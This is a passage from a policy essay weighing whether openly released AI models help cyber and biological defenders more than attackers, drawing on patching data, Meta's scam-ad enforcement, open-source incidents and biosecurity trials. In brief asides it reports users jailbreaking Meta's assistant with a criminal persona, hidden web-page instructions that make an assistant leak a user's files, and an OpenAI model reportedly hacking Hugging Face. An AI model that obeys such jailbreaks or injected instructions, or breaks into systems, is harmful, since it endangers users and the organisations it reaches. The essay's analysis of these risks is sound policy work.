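| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

Even owners who install every patch immediately are too late to stop the first attacks on the flaws in the top row. Owners usually had more than a year to patch the flaws in the bottom row, so those attacks succeed against machines that nobody was maintaining. Somewhat faster patching would prevent the most first attacks in the two middle rows, which contain just under half of the flaws.

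Most figures on repair come from a shorter list of exploited flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organizations completely fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) reports that the sample was more than 13,000 organizations and that the median organization had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11.

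*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records that Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, analyzed for Verizon. Organizations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. (Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer presumably because it runs until an organization has fixed a flaw everywhere.) But the number of cases grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Qualys sells tools for this problem and has an interest in making it look severe. On the other hand, organizations that use such tools probably patch faster than those that don't.

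### What happens if both sides speed up

Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. The share still exposed after t days is

0.5^(t/30).

If a working exploit arrives on day 5, 89% of machines are still exposed. If it arrives on day 1, 98% are.

Now suppose AI makes both sides three times faster. Owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every 10 days, and the exploit arrives after about 1.7 days. The share of machines exposed when it arrives is still 89%, but the exposure lasts a third as long. The last column below averages over all machines, including those patched in time.

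| Who speeds up | Share exposed when the exploit arrives | Average days of exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 89% | 39 |
| Attackers only, from day 5 to day 1 | 98% | 42 |
| Both, by three times | 89% | 13 |
| Defenders only, by three times | 71% | 10 |

The table is fairly encouraging for defenders. They gain a great deal by patching faster, while attackers who already strike early gain little by striking earlier. If AI changed only how fast each side works, a model that helped both sides equally would leave most people safer.

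But an attacker with AI may also be able to break into more machines per day. If he can break into three times as many, he ends up with as many victims as before, despite the shorter exposure.

In Abbasi's data, owners had patched only 12% of cases before CISA listed the flaw. The 88% still exposed is close to the example's invented 89%. The share exposed when attacks began was probably higher, since CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of exploitation. After 28 days, 35% of cases remained unpatched, compared with 27% in 2024. The fall from 88% to 35% is equivalent to patching half of the remaining cases every 21 days, which is faster than the example assumes. Patching then slowed, and about 9% of cases, or 47 million, had no prospect of repair in the near term.

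Those neglected cases account for most of the average exposure if they stay open for a year. They add about 33 days to the average (9% of 365), while all the other cases together add about 20. If AI made organizations that already patch do so three times faster, the average would fall from 53 days to about 40, because the neglected cases would stay open just as long. A threefold improvement for everyone would bring it down to 18.

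### Who adopted AI first?

Attackers took up AI early, mostly for things they could already do. Verizon found that the median attacker had researched or used AI help with 15 known techniques, and some had done so with 40 or 50. Less than 2.5% of the malware attackers built with AI used techniques with few or no earlier examples. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), AI mainly made attackers more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. One password-stealing program looked for AI tools on the victim's computer and used them to search for useful files.

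Neither company thinks AI had transformed attacks by the end of 2025. Kutscher writes that most successful break-ins still came from human and systemic failures, and that he doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches directly resulted from AI. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) goes further than those findings when it claims that AI is accelerating attacks "from months to hours". Google's average time to exploit had already dropped below zero in 2024, when models were much weaker. Criminals have also become faster by organizing better. In 2022 a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to pass control to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

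VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 don't show a rush of new attacks either. The company counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of exploited new flaws with high severity scores rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The two companies count different things, and a trend that appears in only one of their lists isn't very reliable. VulnCheck's count ends before the autonomous ransomware operation reported in July 2026.

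Some defenders also moved quickly. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected companies search their own software for flaws with Mythos Preview, and Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws that month. By late May, IBM and Red Hat had announced Project Lightwell, which TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) describes as a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and deploy tested patches.

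Smaller organizations start much further behind. In the British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They also quote a 2024 World Economic Forum report's warning that the gap between resilient and struggling organizations was "widening at an alarming rate". A firm without a patching policy is unlikely to be an early user of AI for security. Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough for these firms, because attackers with AI will have exploits ready sooner than they do now.

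Companies can be quick to adopt AI in general but slow to use it for defense, and their general use can give attackers more to steal. Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices tripled in a year, from 15% to 45%. Two-thirds of users did so through accounts their employer didn't provide, and they uploaded source code to outside models against company rules more often than any other material.

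### What became of the flaws AI found

Anthropic's reports to open-source projects give the best public record of how quickly people act on the flaws a strong model finds. By May 22, 2026, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to a notice that Openwall (2026) reproduced. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, equal to 12% of the flaws reported.

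An outside count, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is lower. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about 4% of those reported and only 15 more than in September. Anthropic notes that maintainers sometimes release a fix without announcing it, which may explain part of the difference. In June, the prominent security writer Bruce Schneier had already found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its account.

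Both percentages make maintainers look slower than they are, because more than half of the reports went out after VulnCheck's September count. But even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later, unless many of the reports were duplicates or mistakes. Anthropic follows the industry convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery if no patch has appeared.

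Human capacity limited the work at two points, the first at Anthropic. In October the company said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to see everything, and offered a scanner whose results maintainers review themselves.

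That moves reports from Anthropic's queue to the maintainers' queue. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. He examined 34 and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Across the whole ledger, VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports. In *Security Stagflation*, the Center for Internet Security says some programs that pay for flaw reports, including curl's, closed because they could no longer handle the backlog.

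This backlog weakens one of the more hopeful theoretical results. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. At the halfway point of the earlier table, that assumption left attackers with 25 usable flaws. If defenders had fixed only 12% of the flaws they found, attackers would have 47. It also matters less that two copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, because that overlap protects people only if a flaw is patched before an attacker uses it to break in.

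VulnCheck's study of the first half of the year found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 published flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Patrick Garrity, who carried out the study, concluded that giving defenders advanced models was more likely to help them strengthen software than to let attackers find the flaws first. His evidence is a good reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster. But for most of that time Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, and most of the model's discoveries were still secret. Attackers' failure to use those discoveries is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download a model able to find the same flaws.

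### Why defenders are slower

A hospital that wants to patch its booking system has to test the new version, get approval, and wait for a scheduled period when staff may change running systems. Verizon's researchers suggested that patching might have a "speed of light," a limit that no process dependent on human decisions can beat, and Abbasi blames steps like the hospital's for it. The hospital's older scanners may depend on the manufacturer for updates, as industrial equipment with the Heartbleed flaw did. Customers can at least demand a fix from a company that sells them software, but Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget that "there's no one you can call" about some critical open-source projects, which have a handful of unpaid maintainers or none.

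Defenders face further delays when they put an AI model to work. A public agency has to follow its purchasing rules. A hospital's lawyers need to determine whether it may show patient records to an outside company's model, though running an open model on the hospital's own computers would remove some of that difficulty. Someone also has to learn how to use the model and decide what it may change without a person's approval.

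A criminal can try a new model on the day it appears. He needs nobody's approval, ignores privacy law, and doesn't have to keep the victim's systems working. He still faces delays, because he has to avoid the police and make an exploit that works outside a test environment. But most of his delays are technical, and a better model can shorten them directly, while many of the defender's delays come from other people.

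### How defenders could catch up

Owners don't have to fix everything quickly. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 new flaws published. CISA applied this principle in a June 2026 directive that gives US federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Its stated reason was that AI services can help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). At one large agency that CISA studied, just 1% of the flaws needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, CyberScoop (2026) reported. Three days is demanding for a government department, but plausible if so few flaws are subject to the deadline.

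Choosing the right 1% is harder. CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have started using it. Abbasi says a minority of organizations predict which flaws attackers will want and patch them days or weeks before the listing. Organizations fixed 64 million cases in advance in 2025, 30% more than the year before, but the total number of cases grew faster, so the share fixed in advance fell from 17% to 12%.

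Automatic updates leave owners with little to do to get security fixes, so an AI that speeds up Mozilla's engineers also speeds up protection for everyone who uses Firefox. Cloud companies can sometimes block a known attack before their customers have patched anything. For consumers and small offices that use mainstream products, these arrangements may be enough to make it true that defenders put new models to use quickly enough.

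A cloud company keeps its own software current, but customers control their own logins and permissions, and the company can't easily decide which of a customer's employees should be able to read the payroll. Verizon looked at cloud accounts belonging to companies' suppliers and found that only 23% of the suppliers had fully corrected missing or badly configured multi-factor login. For weak passwords and overly broad permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems.

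AI could also write and install the patches. Verizon's speed limit might then no longer apply, because it describes processes that wait for people. Some flaws can already be patched for a few cents each. Project Lightwell and a smaller program at Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, also aim to provide the people this work lacks. Chainguard has committed 100 engineers and wants to be the "maintainer of last resort" for neglected projects. If these programs succeed, the backlog of late 2026 may turn out to be a problem of only the first year. They were only a few months old when Anthropic published its November figures, so the small number of repairs by then isn't a fair test of them.

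### The long run and the years before it

Advocates such as Zuckerberg often defend open release with a claim about the long-run outcome, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis gives that claim some support for software. Someone can accept it and still reject the claim that the period before then will be tolerable. This second claim matters more when deciding whether to release a particular model this year, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

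Suppose cyberattacks cost a country $10 billion a month. A company releases a model openly, and the cost rises to $15 billion a month for a year while system owners catch up. After that, hardened systems bring it down to $8 billion a month permanently. Advocates of open release are right about the long run, but the transition has cost an extra $60 billion, and the country needs 30 months of lower costs to make that up.

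Now suppose the company waits six months, and owners use the time to prepare, cutting their transition from twelve months to six. Costs fall to $8 billion on the same date as with an immediate release, and the country saves $30 billion. If owners do nothing with the six months, the whole transition happens later, and waiting costs the country $12 billion in delayed benefits. The long-run level is $8 billion in every case, so the company can't use it to decide whether to release now or wait. That choice depends on how bad the transition is and on whether defenders would use a delay to prepare.

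The evidence on that last point is mixed. Mozilla used early access to a strong model to fix hundreds of flaws, and CISA shortened its deadlines before AI-driven attacks had become common. But the owners of the 47 million neglected cases probably wouldn't use six more months, since they haven't used the time they had. A delay would help them mainly if someone else did the work, for instance by repairing shared software and delivering the fix automatically.

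An advocate may object, often correctly, that delay by one company achieves little because others release similar models anyway. That lowers the benefit of waiting, but it also means that owners face a series of transitions as better models keep appearing. Maintainers had yet to deal with most of the reports from Mythos Preview when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. If each new model produces findings before people have cleared the last set, the period of higher risk has no fixed end, and nobody can say when a promise about the long run will come true.

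## Do social networks, police and open-source software support the argument?

Social networks, police and open-source software support the argument less than its advocates suggest. Defense has worked at least some of the time in each setting, but mostly for reasons other than greater resources. Meta can delete a scammer's account however good his AI is, but only on Meta's own networks. Police can arrest him if they can identify him and he lives somewhere they can reach. A program's maintainers can fix it for everyone who wants the fix, but nobody can force a fix onto the copy of a model that a criminal keeps on his own computer.

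### Meta's social networks

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg cited Meta's experience as evidence that large actors can hold small ones in check. He wrote that the company protects its social networks with stronger AI than its attackers have.

Meta took down more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centers, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In May 2026 it joined American, Thai and other police forces in an operation against scam networks. It removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and shared intelligence that contributed to 63 arrests, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

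Stronger AI is only part of the reason Meta catches these networks. One group used more than 500,000 accounts and pages to post AI-generated pictures on Facebook and find targets for gift-card fraud. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but a few devices ran a disproportionate share of them. Another group had created about 575,000 accounts in Pakistan and left them almost unused, so Meta had little behavior to examine. Their Hindi names helped expose them, because a program seemed to have generated the names in combinations that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use. A better language model could have fixed the names, but it wouldn't have given the first group more devices.

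Meta can see who registers, from which device, and which accounts act together, and it can delete them all at once. Open weights don't remove this advantage, because a fraudster with an excellent model still needs a Facebook account. He also needs a way to receive and launder money, which Meta says AI has not automated. This supports Zuckerberg's claim for his own networks. But as Mowshowitz objected, many kinds of misuse have no defender who can see as much of what attackers are doing.

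The same threat report describes how people tried to misuse Meta's AI assistant for hacking. Many gave the model a fictional criminal persona to get around its refusals, and several couldn't complete basic tasks on an Android phone. Meta concludes that AI is increasing the number of attackers by lowering the skill they need. Meta could study these users because their requests passed through its servers, where it also runs filters separate from the model. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open on their own computer doesn't send requests to Meta and can leave out the filters.

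Meta published the report in August 2026, the same month as Zuckerberg's essay on the balance of power. Meta warns in the report that as the best models become more accessible, "the gap between attackers and defenders will likely narrow". That is nearly the opposite of what Zuckerberg concluded from Meta's experience in 2024.

The removal figures also don't measure how much fraud Meta misses. Suppose scammers place 100 ads. Meta's systems find 46, users report 4, and the other 50 run unnoticed. Meta can then truthfully say that, of the scam ads it removed, it found 92% before anyone reported them, although it missed half of all the ads. Users do fail to report many scams, and Meta says people often mistake the bait for ordinary junk.

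Blocking also catches some legitimate content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in twelve was a mistake. Meta can tolerate such mistakes better than a hospital could, because it can restore a wrongly deleted post.

### Having resources and choosing to spend them

Internal documents suggest that Meta could have stopped much more fraud than it did. Two Reuters journalists described the documents in articles from November and December 2025, which appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that "higher risk" scam ads appeared on users' screens 15 billion times a day. That estimate includes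 repeat showings of the same ad, so it isn't comparable with the 159 million ads Meta removed in a year.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. It charged other likely scammers higher prices instead. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, banning them all would stop about 90 frauds and wrongly punish about 10 honest businesses, but Meta's rule would keep all 100. Better AI might move some of the frauds above 95%, but managers chose that threshold, which determined how much suspected fraud the company would accept. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes.

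Meta also limited enforcement to protect its revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That limit included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with the most legal risk.

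The documents also bear on Zuckerberg's claim about computing power. Meta had far more of it than any scammer, but a planning document for the first half of 2023 shows that managers told safety staff, including those fighting scammers, to limit their use of the company's computers because Meta was putting so much into virtual reality and AI.

Meta's handling of advertising from China is the closest thing to a test of what the company could do when it tried. In 2024 Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Late that year, after what was described in one document as a "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause its work, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said, and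 other things may have changed in those months. But the simplest explanation is that Meta knew how to remove about half of this advertising and stopped doing so.

Meta rejects this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view, and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He didn't give a corrected figure. He said that the 0.15% was a projection, not a limit, and that Meta charged suspicious advertisers higher prices to make them less competitive. He also said that the China team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) says that reports of scam ads fell by more than half in 15 months. By the end of 2026, Meta also plans to earn 90% of its ad revenue from advertisers whose identity it has checked, up from 70%,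 according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

Some of these improvements are probably real, but the number of scams outsiders can find is a poor measure of progress if the company knows where they will look. Japanese officials were searching Meta's public ad library for scams, and Meta feared they would make it verify all advertisers. Its staff ran the searches the officials were likely to use and deleted the fraudulent ads they found from the library, Facebook and Instagram. They aimed to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", according to another Reuters report on the documents, carried in Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026). This removed some fraud but also made the remaining problem look smaller than it was.

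An outside estimate of scam advertising is much higher than Meta's figures suggest. Gen (2026) found that nearly one in three ads it analyzed from Meta's data for the European Union and Britain was scam-related. Gen sells protection against scams and profits from public worry about them, so its figure needs independent confirmation. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports that Rhode Island's attorney general sued Meta on October 22, 2026, alleging that it knowingly helped create scam ads and profited from them. No court has ruled on that claim. In an earlier case, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). That is a reasonable legal defense, but it weakens the case for using Meta's networks as a model of how the strong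 protect the weak.

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay relies on competing interests to keep institutions in check, but the interests of Meta and a scam advertiser only partly conflict. Scams drive users away over time, as Meta says, but Meta earns money immediately from every scam ad it runs. PPC Land found that the essay never mentions advertising.

Some defenders don't have this conflict. A hospital earns nothing from ransomware, so if it spends too little on security, cost is the more likely reason.

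### Police, armies and guns

The interview exposed a weakness in LeCun's comparison with police and armies. Perrigo raised their monopoly on force, and LeCun pointed to how easily Americans can buy guns. LeCun accepted that the police have a legal monopoly on force in most of the country, but said that many people have "insanely powerful weapons". When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said he considered it a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

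LeCun was right that police can keep order without being the only people who are armed. But in his own example, society survives wide access to weapons while many people are killed with them. He ended by saying the question is whether there is a way for AI to go right. There may well be one, but that wouldn't show that open release leads to it.

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, made the same comparison in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* in August 2026. He likens Zuckerberg's position to the slogan that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun, and asks readers to imagine giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. He points out that Cold War strategists spent their careers working out how to keep a nuclear balance stable between two main players, while this one would have billions. He also fears a period of "security carnage"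 before any balance arrived, and thinks it telling that Zuckerberg makes an exception for biological threats.

Wroe's gun comparison is too harsh in one respect. Unlike a gun, a model can make its owner less vulnerable, by helping to find and fix the flaw that an attacker would have used. Wroe grants that AI is more than a weapon, and his comparison fits better for harms such as fraud, where there is nothing to patch. The Cold War is also an odd comparison for ordinary crime. Large societies rely heavily on police and courts to keep order, not on a balance of terror among millions of armed individuals, and neither guns nor computing power alone can replace those institutions.

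If a bank blocks a fraudster, he can try again tomorrow. If the police arrest him, they stop all his attempts and may deter other fraudsters. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 0.5% chance of leading to his arrest. On average, he will make about 200 attempts before the police catch him, and about two will succeed. The police can catch him after the fact, without a better computer than his.

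But investigators can handle only so many cases. If AI multiplies the number of attempts by ten and the police still solve the same number, the chance of arrest per attempt falls to 0.05%. The same fraudster can then expect to make 2,000 attempts before being arrested, of which 20 succeed. AI could also help detectives sort evidence or trace payments, and extra computing power would be useful for that, but it can't give them the legal right to enter a house in another country.

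Online crime often crosses borders. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its advertising business in China concluded that fraudulent advertisers there face "little or no risk", because the government doesn't interfere when the victims are abroad. A police investigator in Edmonton helped trace C$65,000 that scammers had taken using a Canadian air force recruiter's hacked Facebook account. He told Reuters that the money had gone into Nigerian bank accounts "that we can't touch". Pressure on scam centers in Southeast Asia has partly moved the business elsewhere, according to Meta, although Sri Lanka has since arrested more than a thousand foreigners tied to cybercrime. Arrests happen where a government is willing to make them, and the number of well-meaning people with AI models has little effect on that.

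Armies can also threaten retaliation, which may restrain a government that has cities and bases to lose. The threat is weak if nobody can prove who attacked.

Police can still arrest a criminal who uses open weights, but they may have less evidence to help them find him, since no developer holds a payment record or a log of his requests. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that victims benefit from having a liable party to turn to, as Hugging Face did when an OpenAI model hacked into its systems. He says controls on models aren't foolproof but still make a difference, like locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table.

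### What open-source software shows

Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open-source software has historically been more secure because more people can examine it. Programmers have long expressed this idea with Eric Raymond's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Users can check public code for themselves, and anyone with the skill can write a fix without waiting for the owner.

Attackers can also read open-source code. The computer scientist Ross Anderson showed in 2002 that, under standard assumptions about how testing removes flaws, publishing a program's code helps attackers and defenders equally. Openness helps one side more only when those assumptions fail, and the failure can favor either side. Studies comparing open and closed programs have trouble settling which side gains more, because the programs also differ in size, popularity and the number of people looking for flaws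 in them.

Heartbleed is a well-known failure of the many-eyeballs theory. The flaw let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. It was in OpenSSL's public code for about two years before researchers at Google and at the security company Codenomicon found it independently in 2014. Hundreds of thousands of secure websites were vulnerable. OpenSSL had very little money and only one full-time developer. Many rich companies depended on the program, and any of them could have paid for a careful review. A group of them, including Facebook, set up a fund for neglected projects only after the flaw became public.

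In 2024, openness both let an attacker into a software project and helped expose the attack. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Its volunteer maintainer was short of time, and other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed him to accept more help. Jia Tan gained the authority to publish new versions, then added a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key take control of affected machines over the internet. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second too long. Because he could examine the code, he traced the delay to xz and warned the public before the backdoor reached most users.

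Advocates can fairly cite Freund as an honest outsider who protected millions of people. But Jia Tan was also an outsider, and hid part of the backdoor in files that reviewers were unlikely to read. Freund found it through an unrelated performance problem, so nobody can count on the next backdoor being found in time.

Even if publishing code always made it safer, publishing a model's weights would not help in the same way. A programmer can read the lines of OpenSSL and see what each one does. People can test a model and study parts of how it works, but they can't read 816 billion weights and delete the ones that help it write malware. Artzi points out another difference, which is that open-source software prospers on contributed labor, while training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Volunteers can fine-tune a released model cheaply, but few could afford to train its successor.

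The biggest difference between open-source software and open models is who wants the correction. When OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed, website owners installed the new version because the flaw endangered them. Keeping the old version wouldn't help an attacker break into a server whose owner had updated. If a company finds that its open model gives good advice on breaking into hospital networks and publishes a safer version, honest users may switch, but an attacker who wants that advice has no reason to, because his old copy still works. Wroe makes the same distinction when he says that security experts worry mainly about deliberate misuse, and that having many people improve a model can't prevent it.

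Open release can make models safer, much as it does open-source software, for some faults that harm the user. For example, a web page can contain hidden instructions that trick an AI assistant into sending its user's files to a stranger. The user wants a corrected model and will install it, and outside researchers who can inspect the weights may help find the problem sooner. A model that writes insecure code for honest programmers is a similar case.

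Defenders can also make an attacker's old model less useful by fixing the software it targets, so a model that is dangerous in 2026 might be fairly harmless against the software of 2030. Publishing the software's code can speed this up, because anyone can then check it for flaws. This is partly why Anthropic could report flaws to so many open-source projects, using a model whose weights it kept private. Meta says it has run AI over thousands of open-source libraries used in critical infrastructure.

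## Does the argument hold for biological weapons?

The resource argument is weaker for biological weapons than for anything else its advocates discuss. Governments, hospitals and drug companies have far more money, staff and computing power than anyone likely to start an epidemic on purpose, probably by a wider margin than in cybersecurity. But they need months or years to turn those resources into protection, and one successful attack could kill a very large number of people first. The main reason for optimism is that such attacks are difficult, but nobody knows how much easier AI models make them.

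### Why people are harder to protect than software

Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox and deliver the fix to most users within days. A vaccine is the closest equivalent for people, but a factory has to make every dose, and someone has to give it to a person who agrees to take it. Treatments help people who are already ill, if they can get to a hospital with a free bed and the right drug. Detecting an outbreak protects nobody until health officials act. Masks, air filters and other physical barriers slow the spread of a disease, and they work best if people have them before the outbreak.

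A hospital hit by ransomware can disconnect its computers and restore its files from a backup, but deaths from a biological attack are irreversible. A contagious disease also keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped, including into countries the attacker never thought about. A success rate that banks can tolerate for fraud would therefore be intolerable for biological attacks, as in the earlier arithmetic about a thousand attempts.

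Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious uses of the company's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that people can use the same information to create a bioweapon, an antidote or a vaccine. This is Andreessen's point about symmetrical tools, and it's true of the information. But the makers of a vaccine then have to prove that it is safe for healthy people and produce hundreds of millions of doses, while an attacker doesn't have to do either.

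### Amodei's benchmark

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised this objection in July 2026 in a statement the company published in response to the industry letter on open weights. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that capable models might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas defense would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His benchmark was Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid for the rapid development and manufacture of Covid-19 vaccines. He presented the danger as a possibility that testing before release should confirm or rule out.

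| Date | Event | Days since the genome was public |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| January 13, 2020 | Moderna settles on the design of its vaccine | 2 |
| March 16, 2020 | The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| May 15, 2020 | The US government announces Warp Speed | 125 |
| July 27, 2020 | Large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines begin | 198 |
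| December 11, 2020 | US regulators authorize the Pfizer vaccine | 335 |
| December 18, 2020 | They authorize the Moderna vaccine | 342 |
| April 19, 2021 | Every American adult is eligible | 464 |

"Multi-year" overstates the time to the first authorized vaccine, which came eleven months after the genome was published and seven months after the program began. It is about right for the time needed to protect most of the world. At the end of 2021, nearly two years after the genome was published, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The program was also partly lucky. Scientists had already studied related viruses and the mRNA technique for years, and vaccines turned out to work well against this virus, whereas four decades of research have not produced an effective vaccine against HIV.

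The timeline suggests that better AI would have saved little time at the design stage, because Moderna needed only two days. Testing the vaccines in people and building up production took most of the year. The large trials had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease, and more computing power doesn't make that happen sooner. AI might help with other parts, for example by picking candidates that are less likely to fail, but most of the delay, like the delay in patching a hospital's booking system, came from people having to do things in a fixed order.

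In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, proposed having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. The G7 governments backed the idea. The plan is to do much of the work in advance by preparing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories ready. On that schedule, a Covid vaccine would have been ready by April 20, 2020, when the world had recorded fewer than 200,000 deaths from the disease. The world had recorded about 1.6 million by the time the United States first authorized a vaccine.

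Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. Suppose health officials notice an outbreak at 1,000 cases, and the number of cases grows at a steady rate until a vaccine stops it.

| Speed of spread | Cases if the vaccine takes 100 days | Cases if it takes 335 days |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 days | About 1 million | Most of the population |
| Doubles every 30 days | About 10,000 | About 2.3 million |

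The real numbers would be worse than those in the table, because no vaccine stops an epidemic on the day it is ready. But the table shows that slowing the spread matters as much as getting a vaccine sooner, and that doing both helps far more than doing either alone. Governments can pay for both if they spend the money before the outbreak.

### How much do models help a novice?

Successful biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, gives the simplest reason, which is that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom have both the biological skill and the resources, and even resources may not be enough. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts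 at biological weapons had failed. Amodei fears that AI will supply the missing skill to people who already have the motive.

Written tests make that fear look justified. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a similar test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices outscored the experts but did much worse than the models did alone.

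*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, a laboratory trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' extra safety filters switched off.

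Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no evidence that AI helped, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had planned for a success rate of about 19% without AI, but the work proved much harder.

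The participants with AI did somewhat better than those without it on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced people's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

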